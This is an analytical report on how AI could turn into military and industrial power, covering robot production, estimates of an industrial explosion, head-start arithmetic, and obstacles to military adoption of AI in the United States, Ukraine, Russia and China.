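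Such a site is a tempting target. A $35,000 Shahed drone that destroyed a thousandth of a $30 billion data centre would do $30 million of damage, more than 850 times the drone's price. Preventing that would justify firing a Patriot interceptor, but data centres that need protection compete for interceptors with cities, air bases and power stations, and Gulf states have to buy them abroad.

An owner who loses a data centre can still run the model on rented computers if there are copies elsewhere. But the AI can do less work until the owner finds enough replacements, which may take months if chips are scarce. Drones that carry their own guidance computers would be unaffected. A force that depends on distant data centres for planning and coordination is more vulnerable, and needs either spare computing capacity in a safer country or commanders who can manage without the AI.

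## Robots and factories that build more factories

The forecasts for electricity and the plans for shells and interceptors assume that people build the factories and work in them. If AI could direct robots well enough to do the work of builders, machinists and electricians, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how fast an economy could grow. Its factories could produce the robots, machines and power stations needed for more factories. Researchers call this rapid, self-expanding growth an industrial explosion. It might let a country with a small population build a large industry, or it might make it impossible for other countries to catch up with today's big manufacturers.

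### The robots in use today

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Most of these robots are programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China.

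| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | About 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | About 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | About 7,800 | −11% |
| France | About 4,500 | −8% |

The European Union as a whole installed 11% fewer robots than in 2024 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). China also makes many of its own robots. Chinese suppliers provided 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed there (Xinhua, 2026, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*), five times as many as the United States installed from all suppliers.

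China has about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). But China has few robots relative to its workforce. IFR counts 166 per 10,000 manufacturing workers there, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. A mid-sized country can evidently automate more thoroughly than a much larger one, even with fewer robots in total.

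These arms are a long way from building factories by themselves. Most repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and a stock that grows by 9% a year takes eight years to double. Newer kinds of robot are multiplying faster from a much smaller base, as Denain and Rivière estimate:

| | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
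| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this speculative, because today's humanoids can do little useful work and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Unitree, a Chinese company, charges about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid. Tesla reportedly aims to sell its adult-sized Optimus for $20,000. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year at a factory where it aims to make 10,000.

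### How fast factories have expanded before

A robot that could do most manual work would set off a rush of orders. Past wars give some idea of how industry responds to such a rush. Denain and Rivière compare how much output grew each year before and during several production surges. A figure of 2 means output doubled in a year.

| | Yearly growth factor before | During the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
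|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells after 2022 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Synthetic rubber is the best parallel for a new industry. Car plants could switch to making tanks and aircraft, but almost no synthetic rubber industry existed to convert, and building one took four years even with wartime money. Each of these cases also concerns a single product. A government that wants more tanks can take steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy, but an economy trying to double all its heavy industry at once has nowhere else to take them from.

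Factories take time to build, too. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial car production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think China could build robot factories in six to nine months regardless of cost, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. Most Western countries need two years or more. They can save time by converting existing car plants, as Ford did at Louisville in eight to ten months.

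Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on 60% of the output that Agility hopes for, and car plants have a similar output per square foot. Agility's factory now makes at most 500 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. At that rate, making 10 million would take 1.4 billion square feet. The estimate of 110 million therefore depends on humanoid makers producing as much per square foot as car makers do.

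The parts most likely to run short are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. A simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, the type that carries heavy loads in the legs, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times present output. Tesla's dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

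But reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, because their tolerances are thousandths of a millimetre and their factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a surge in demand. Chinese firms, which have suppliers, assemblers and customers close together, are already challenging the established Japanese makers. If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, with 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. Like their drone estimates, these figures assume that people do the work.

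### How an industry could copy itself

Robots and factories would reproduce as a group, so no single robot would need to build a copy of itself. Some machines would dig ore, others would smelt it, and plants would turn the metal into motors, gears, machine tools and cables. Other plants would assemble these into robots, trucks and cranes. The robots would then build new mines, mills and power stations and install the machines in them. Each round would leave the industry larger, so the next round could add more. If people still had to do one of these jobs, growth could continue only as long as there were enough people to do it.

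In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and get advice as they work. Robots then take over physical work until factories run without people. Eventually the machines become very small, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and suggest that the shortest doubling time for machines might be days or weeks. But engineers know of no way to build a machine that copies itself as a rat does, so this last stage is far more speculative than automated factories.

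One estimate is that physical output could rise about tenfold in the stage when AI directs human workers. This combines a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run organisations and two for office workers moving into manual jobs. It is probably too high for a whole economy. Good advice can reduce waste and idle time, but making ten times as much steel still requires far more ore, furnaces and electricity.

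Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast automated factories could double. The one they trust more compares factories' annual output with the value of their equipment and buildings. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so putting all that value into new plant would have doubled the stock in about two years. They expect good AI management to cut this time by a factor of two to four, which gives roughly a year or less after allowing for some costs the calculation leaves out.

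The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots would soon require building new factories quickly. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years to account for this, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

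### An estimate from every industry at once

The factory calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and construction firms that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and in a more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Both use the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

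Let *x* be the list of what every industry produces in a year. Some of that output is used up as materials, some replaces worn-out equipment, some becomes new equipment and people consume the rest:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* d*x*/d*t* + *c*.

Here *A* holds the materials needed per dollar of output, *D* the replacements and *B* the buildings and equipment. To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption *c* to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate *g*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *gx*. That gives

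(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The solution gives both the growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

Suppose a single industry makes machines, and each dollar of annual output uses 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts and requires 70 cents of equipment. That leaves 40 cents for expansion, so the industry can grow at 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57 a year and double in ln 2 ÷ 0.57 = 1.2 years.

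Binder adds the costs of automation in steps. In the table, each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| | Doubling time with plants working present hours (years) | With plants running round the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 1.5 | 1.2 |
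| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots hardly affects the result. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers, and robot production takes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction and machinery take up 37%, compared with 6% in the American economy today. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 1.2 to 2.1 years. A shortage of reducers could therefore delay the start of growth, but after that, steel, machine tools and buildings would matter more.

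Binder's figures agree with Davidson and Hadshar's. Both rely on American data about the value of equipment relative to output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the methods were independent. A rougher calculation by Binder, which assumes free labour, gives 1.8 years for Germany, 1.4 for Japan, 1.3 for the United States and 1.0 for France. Binder had no reliable data for China but expects it to be somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery per unit of output.

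*The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers what would happen if automated factories used cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, had no offices, and returned to older methods wherever those need less machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne, which would be worthwhile if robots were cheap. Binder's central estimate with all these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the one-year figure because nobody has tried combining these methods.

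Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If a dollar of equipment can produce *a* dollars of new equipment a year, but each new piece takes *d* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*e<sup>−*gd*</sup>. A half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to 18 when *a* = 0.6, and from 4 months to 7 when *a* = 2. Better robots would therefore bring less and less benefit unless they also shortened construction.

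All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has now. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast that mix could change, assuming full automation and no fall in living standards. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, to measure the size of the whole economy.

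| Output of utilities | Present hours (years from the start) | Round the clock (years from the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

If plants ran round the clock, new equipment took half a year to come into use, and people invested half of GDP, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 years. Binder's robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year, which roughly fits what Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could build. A war that began two years after full automation would therefore depend mostly on industry that already existed.

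Binder's calculation is reliable only if an industry with twice the inputs produces twice the output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces other forecasts, including earlier work by Davidson, to growth models in which extra capital never brings diminishing returns. Binder accounts for worse ore and scarcer fuel, but not for crowded sites or congested ports.

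Advanced chips are another uncertainty. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip production might be the main bottleneck because of its complex supply chain and long lead times. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but had not investigated in detail. Even if chips are a small share of equipment by value, a shortage can still stop production if nothing can replace them, as with the Chinese magnets used in drone motors.

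The largest assumption is that AI will be able to do all the work. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can show how fast factories could multiply without workers, but not when robots will be able to wire a substation or repair a blast furnace.

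### What a head start is worth

Suppose output doubles every *T* years and one country starts *L* years before a rival of the same size. By the time the rival starts, the leader's output has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>.

If a follower's production grows as fast as the leader's, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor. In Binder's example, production doubles every year and the leader is two years ahead, so it produces four times as much as the follower.

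A smaller country can use its head start to make up for its size. If it begins with 1/*K* of its rival's industrial base, it draws level when 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> = *K*, so it needs a lead of

*L* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*K*).

For a country with one-tenth of its rival's base, log<sub>2</sub>(10) is about 3.3, so it needs a lead of 3.3 doubling times.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead | Lead needed with one-tenth of the rival's base |
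|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times the output | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 30 years | 1.05 times | 100 years |

The last row is close to how fast economies have grown in recent history, which is why small countries have rarely overtaken large ones by being first with a new production method. With a one-year doubling time, the lead a small country needs to do this is about as long as it takes to deliver a missile order.

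Because growth starts slowly, the small country is still behind when its lead ends. On Binder's path with present working hours, output eventually doubles about every 1.3 years, so the small country needs a 4.3-year lead to catch up. But its output has only doubled by the time its rival starts, leaving it a fifth of the rival's size. It then grows quickly while the rival goes through its own slow years, and they draw level almost eight years later. Until then, the larger country could use its greater output to attack or blockade the smaller one.

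A country can also catch up by growing faster. If both start together, the small country doubles every *T*<sub>1</sub> years and its rival every *T*<sub>2</sub>, it draws level after

log<sub>2</sub>(*K*) ÷ (1/*T*<sub>1</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>2</sub>) years.

If a country's industrial base doubles every year, and its rival's base is ten times larger (*K* = 10) but doubles every 1.5 years, the country needs about ten years to catch up. So better AI that makes factories grow 50% faster helps a country with a small base much less than one might expect.

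### Why the larger economy might pull away

The lead-time formulas assume that a large economy and a small one double in the same time. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens if larger economies grow faster. Output then follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Differentiating gives d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², so the growth rate is *kY*, which rises in proportion to output. More production could speed up growth in this way if it paid for more research and gave manufacturers more practice. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

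If two countries have outputs of 10 and 1, and *k* = 0.01, the larger grows by 10% a year at first and the smaller by 1%. After five years their outputs are 20 and 1.05, and after nine they are 100 and 1.1, so a 10-to-1 lead has become about 91 to 1. The equation gives the larger country infinite output after ten years, which is impossible, but that country could be far ahead before physical limits slowed it down.

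Davidson doubts that one country could do this in practice, partly because countries trade. Two countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than two small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, and Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share alone through a lead in AI.

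Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, a country would regain its old output in about 1.6 years. This assumes its factories keep growing at full speed while it learns to make the parts it can no longer import. Learning to make the machines that print advanced chips, which the United States buys from the Dutch company ASML, could take much longer.

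Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. The leader has to invent new machines, while others can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works. American companies would compete to sell AI services and robots abroad, so the government would have to block these very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a country or bloc could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

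Even if the best AI is American, the new factories may appear elsewhere, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could make a great deal of money by directing workers in German plants, for example. The first self-copying robots might then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. This would spread industry to more countries, but mainly to those that already have factories.

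Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company had $1 trillion of physical capital and everybody else had $400 trillion. After nine doublings, the company would have $512 trillion. To do this during a nine-month lead in AI, it would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled every year, the company would need more than eight years to overtake everybody else, even if their capital didn't grow. A company could therefore lead in AI without coming close to the industrial capacity of a large state.

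### Whether automation lets small states in

Binder argues that a state with few people but an automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous state without one. This is the best argument that automation could let more countries turn AI into military power, since a country such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates could have capital, energy and land but never enough workers. But the comparison is with a rival that has not automated. If both countries automate, the one that started with more factories is ahead again.

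Starting small is less of a handicap than it seems, as long as no larger rival has begun. In a simple version of Binder's model, a country that invests 13% of its GDP a year in automated industry doubles its output in about five years, while one that invests 0.1% takes about 12. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because most of the growth comes from factories building more factories rather than from the original money.

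But the small country would have to buy its first machine tools, chips and robots from abroad. Binder assumes that a fast-growing economy makes all its new equipment itself, in about 400 industries, and a country of five million people could hardly start with all of these. Today the sellers are usually in China, the United States or one of their close trading partners. A seller could refuse, or could supply robots but not the machines that make them.

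Raw materials look plentiful for the world as a whole. Mining is only about 1% of output, so a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital, but aluminium could replace much of the copper. Oil is the main exception, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of the reserves. Binder estimates that, with round-the-clock work, switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is too little.

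A country can still run out of materials that the world has in abundance. Dysprosium, a metal that lets strong magnets work at high temperatures, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Australia has ore, sunlight and space, while Singapore has almost none of these. So in an automated economy, a large and varied territory could matter more than a large population.

Blockade is a serious threat to a country that depends on imports, and fast growth uses up any stockpile sooner. A dysprosium stockpile that would last five years at a constant rate of use would last a little over two years if use doubled every year. The blockading country would also have time to act, since the first doubling takes years and new power stations and steel mills are visible in satellite images. Small states inside an alliance that controls the sea routes would be much safer than those outside one.

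Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that workers whose other tasks have been automated can do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. On the slower path, that growth would take about nine years. This works only if people can learn the remaining tasks. Former shop assistants could probably learn to load trucks within a week, but they could not commission a chip factory.

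Past automation gives another reason for caution about sudden leaps. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that when automation proceeds continuously, firms switch a task from a worker to a machine just when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, as machines improve faster than people do. Robots that only match the cost of workers would therefore raise productivity little at first, although factories could still make more robots.

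Tasks that are hard to automate also make a large population an advantage again. If people must do one task in 20, a country with 5 million workers can run an economy that would otherwise need 100 million, while a country with 100 million workers can run one that would otherwise need 2 billion. The small country produces far more than before, but its economy is still one-twentieth the size of the large country's. It could perhaps deter a large neighbour, but it could not outproduce one that had also automated.

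### Losing the race for AI and winning the industrial one

The country with the best AI may not build the most factories with it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry. China already makes more of the parts and builds faster.

Faster construction alone could let China's industry outgrow the West's. Binder assumes that equipment sits idle for about half of a project's construction time on average. If factories take nine months to build in China and two years in the West, and equipment could otherwise double in 14 months, then industry doubles every 1.4 years in China and every 1.7 in the West. After five years, China's industry would be about 60% larger than that of a Western rival that started at the same size. The West could reduce this gap by converting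 old plants.

Investment matters even more. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, then after two years one that did so would have about twice the output of one that reinvested half. An authoritarian government may find it easier to hold down consumption, although democracies did so during the Second World War.

Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. That is doubtful if the growth comes from copying existing factories. The economy Binder describes doubles with no new technology, so a country with such an economy could have twice as many missiles as its rival without having better ones.

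The head start in AI that the United States would need to catch up with China's industry depends on how industry is measured. China installs about nine times as many robots as the United States, so if industrial capacity doubled every year, the head start would have to last 3.2 years. China uses only 2.3 times as much electricity, and by that measure 1.2 years would be enough. If Japan, South Korea and Germany pooled their industry with the United States, China would install 2.7 times as many robots as the group, and a head start of about a year and a half would close the gap.

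## Putting AI to use in armed forces

Automated factories could supply an armed force with far more drones than it knows how to use. Suppose a brigade receives 5,000 AI-guided drones. Technicians have to link them to the satellites, scouts and radios that find targets, on frequencies that the brigade's own jammers don't block. Testers have to check that the drones don't attack friendly vehicles. Pilots and mechanics need training, and officers need a doctrine, or agreed way of fighting, to decide when to send drones instead of firing artillery. The procurement office has to keep buying new versions as the enemy adapts, and the commander has to be willing to depend on the drones.

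Ukraine's experience shows that the systems drones connect to matter as much as the drones. The Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* attributes the war's more effective methods to drones combined with civilian and military sensor networks and digital command systems.

### Eight obstacles in the American military

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026) identifies eight groups of factors that slow the American military's adoption of autonomous drones.

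Some problems are technical. A small drone can't carry the computer that the best models need. The best object-detection models that fit on one perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. People can also fool AI systems. US Marines, for example, got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Military culture is another obstacle. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade found that drones and Apache helicopters succeeded in up to 95% of missions when they worked together, compared with 80% alone. The Army later paired its Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that could not take off as quickly or fly in the same weather. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

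The Replicator programme ran into bureaucracy. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition.

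Politics can keep old equipment in service. For more than a decade, the Air Force has wanted to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and buy something that copes better with jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly blocked this because they disliked the replacement plans.

One industrial obstacle is competition from the AI industry for equipment. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds unmanned ships, needs the same Caterpillar engines that data-centre builders buy for their generators.

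The Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, spent most of its short career in testing. It first flew in 2013, a year after the Navy ordered it, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to get rid of it. Too little testing also causes problems. The Switchblade reached the field quickly, but its early trials had not prepared it for the jamming in Ukraine.

The people who use new equipment then have to trust it. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training for such mistrust.

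The last obstacle is oversight. American pilots report that they waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If AI cut the planning of a strike from 20 minutes to one, the whole process would shrink from 25 minutes to six with a five-minute wait, but only from 80 minutes to 61 with an hour's wait.

Steckler expects a total war with a power such as China to remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles, and to change military culture after some early failures. Shortages of parts, the hardest technical problems and some of the training requirements would remain. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and pilots began training soon afterwards. Although Ukraine had every reason to hurry, the first jets did not arrive until August 2024, and it needed several more months before it could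 fly them consistently.

The study relies on interviews and Steckler's own service, and it does not estimate how many months of delay each obstacle causes, so it is stronger evidence that the obstacles exist than of which one matters most.

### Four theories of who adopts new weapons

Political scientists disagree about why some armed forces make good use of an innovation and others don't. In Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the outcome depends on financial intensity, which is how much the innovation costs to adopt, and organisational capital, which is a force's ability to change how it works. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, sets out the main cases. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational capital, so most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them instead of building their own.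 Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it operates. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. If military AI is close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly, and countries such as Singapore and Brazil could lead or follow closely. If the most important systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian equivalent, only a few leading powers will have them. In either case, the strongest military may fail to reorganise to use AI. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The United States and Japan, which had invested less in battleships, realised that carriers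 could attack on their own.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli are more sceptical that weapons spread. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argue that manufacturers of advanced weapons need laboratories, test sites and experience that they can't easily borrow from other fields. Armed forces then need organisation and infrastructure to use the weapons. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt attack drones, reconnaissance drones and unmanned combat aircraft.

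In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how armies fight than on what they fight with. He describes a "modern system" of cover, concealment, dispersal and cooperation between different kinds of troops, which lets an army survive modern firepower. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to air warfare in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They examined recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones still needed skilled people, electronic warfare and other expensive support. They also found that technology matters more in the air than in Biddle's account of land warfare.

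In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need many other changes before they bring large benefits. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not get the main benefit until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

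Such technologies favour militaries that can draw on a broad civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than any other buyer in the country. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt its messages, so the Germans knew its marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

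Ding and Dafoe test whether Russia was simply backward by looking at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them were as good as foreign ones. This is some evidence that electricity posed a special problem, but the test compares only two countries. Russia also relied on Germany for submarine engines, so it needed a strong industry for submarines too.

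The theories lead to different expectations about how many states could turn AI into military power. Biddle's book does not cover AI, so the row for it is an inference.

| | What is scarce | How many states could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Money and the ability to reorganise | Many if commercial AI is enough, few if it isn't |
| Gilli and Gilli | Specialised experience, organisation and infrastructure | Only the richest and most advanced |
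| Biddle | Skill in using forces | Any with a well-trained military |
| Ding and Dafoe | Engineers and industry across the civilian economy | Few, and slowly |

Ding and Dafoe come closest to the idea that industry limits who can turn AI into military power, although by industry they mean AI engineers and computing infrastructure more than explosives plants.

Horowitz's theory is the hardest to test because organisational capital is hard to measure before a force has tried to change. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a sign of rigidity, but Gilli and Gilli argue in H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better sign. For armed forces, Horowitz suggests high research spending, a young organisation and a broad view of the mission as signs of openness. These signs conflict for the American military, which spends heavily on research but is old and attached to crewed aircraft.

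### How Ukraine and Russia adapted

Many of Ukraine's changes in technology and tactics have come from soldiers in the field, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but now it takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." Soldiers can do this because the drones are cheap and there are many others to try. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, counted 41 new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2022, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Drones account for almost all of this growth.

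Ukraine's senior commanders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed crude. They changed their minds when the alternative was to lose more ground. The drone force also needed a great deal of labour. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. At that rate, the training adds up to roughly 12,500 years. Ukrainian drones and jammers still interfere with one another, and engineers spend hours making each AI program work with each type of drone.

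Russia started behind Ukraine in small drones and caught up using a different approach. The Carnegie Endowment describes a centralised system in which the state chooses new weapons and expands their production. By spring 2026 the two countries were each ahead in some areas, and both had moved far beyond usual Western practice. The Kyiv Independent judged around May that Ukraine's drone programmes had begun to outperform Russia's at every level. That may reflect a better system, but a Ukrainian newspaper's wartime assessment is weak evidence.

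Russia's military is old and hierarchical, yet it reorganised much of its fighting around drones within a few years. This fits poorly with the theory that such organisations resist change. War seems to have brought about the kind of adaptation in Russia that organisational flexibility made possible in Ukraine.

Ukraine and Russia also changed faster than Ding and Dafoe's theory would suggest, though neither has a leading AI industry. A defender of the theory could answer that drones are only one application of AI. Russia built excellent electric mines in the 19th century but failed to electrify its military as a whole. AI-guided drones may be a similar case if Ukraine and Russia do not use AI equally well in logistics, intelligence and command.

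Some evidence also supports Biddle's view. Drones have made concealment harder, but it is no less important. War on the Rocks discusses two neighbouring positions that faced the same assault. One held out for ten days and the other did not survive, possibly because it exposed itself to drones. This single example proves little, but RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* also reports that Ukrainian forces are developing new ways to combine different kinds of troops and weapons.

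### What the American and Chinese militaries have managed

The American military has adopted AI fastest in offices and command posts. Its Maven system, in development since 2017, finds potential targets in images and other data. An American intelligence official says that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000.

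In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. The number of targets processed and the number struck measure different things, because many potential targets are never worth attacking. But the gap between them suggests that aircraft, munitions and approvals limited the number of strikes more than target processing did. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

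Horowitz explained in 2018 why Maven would be easy to adopt. Software that analyses drone footage doesn't threaten fighter pilots or other high-status officers, unlike a drone that replaces their aircraft. His example of such a drone was the X-47B, which could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself but never got production funding. The slow progress of Replicator and the quick spread of Maven fit this prediction well.

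The United States can also move quickly with simple weapons. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed. The drone was used in combat less than a year later. American units had little to learn before using it, since they already knew how to fire long-range missiles at fixed targets. Flying FPV drones is a newer skill. The Army's new course in small attack drones lasts three weeks and the Marines' drone courses last two to 15 days, far less than the three months that Ukrainians consider the minimum.

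There is less evidence about China. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", a slogan about officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The slogan is partly meant to make officers train harder, so it is a poor measure of how they would fight. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its military has few other ways to learn how its officers would perform in one.

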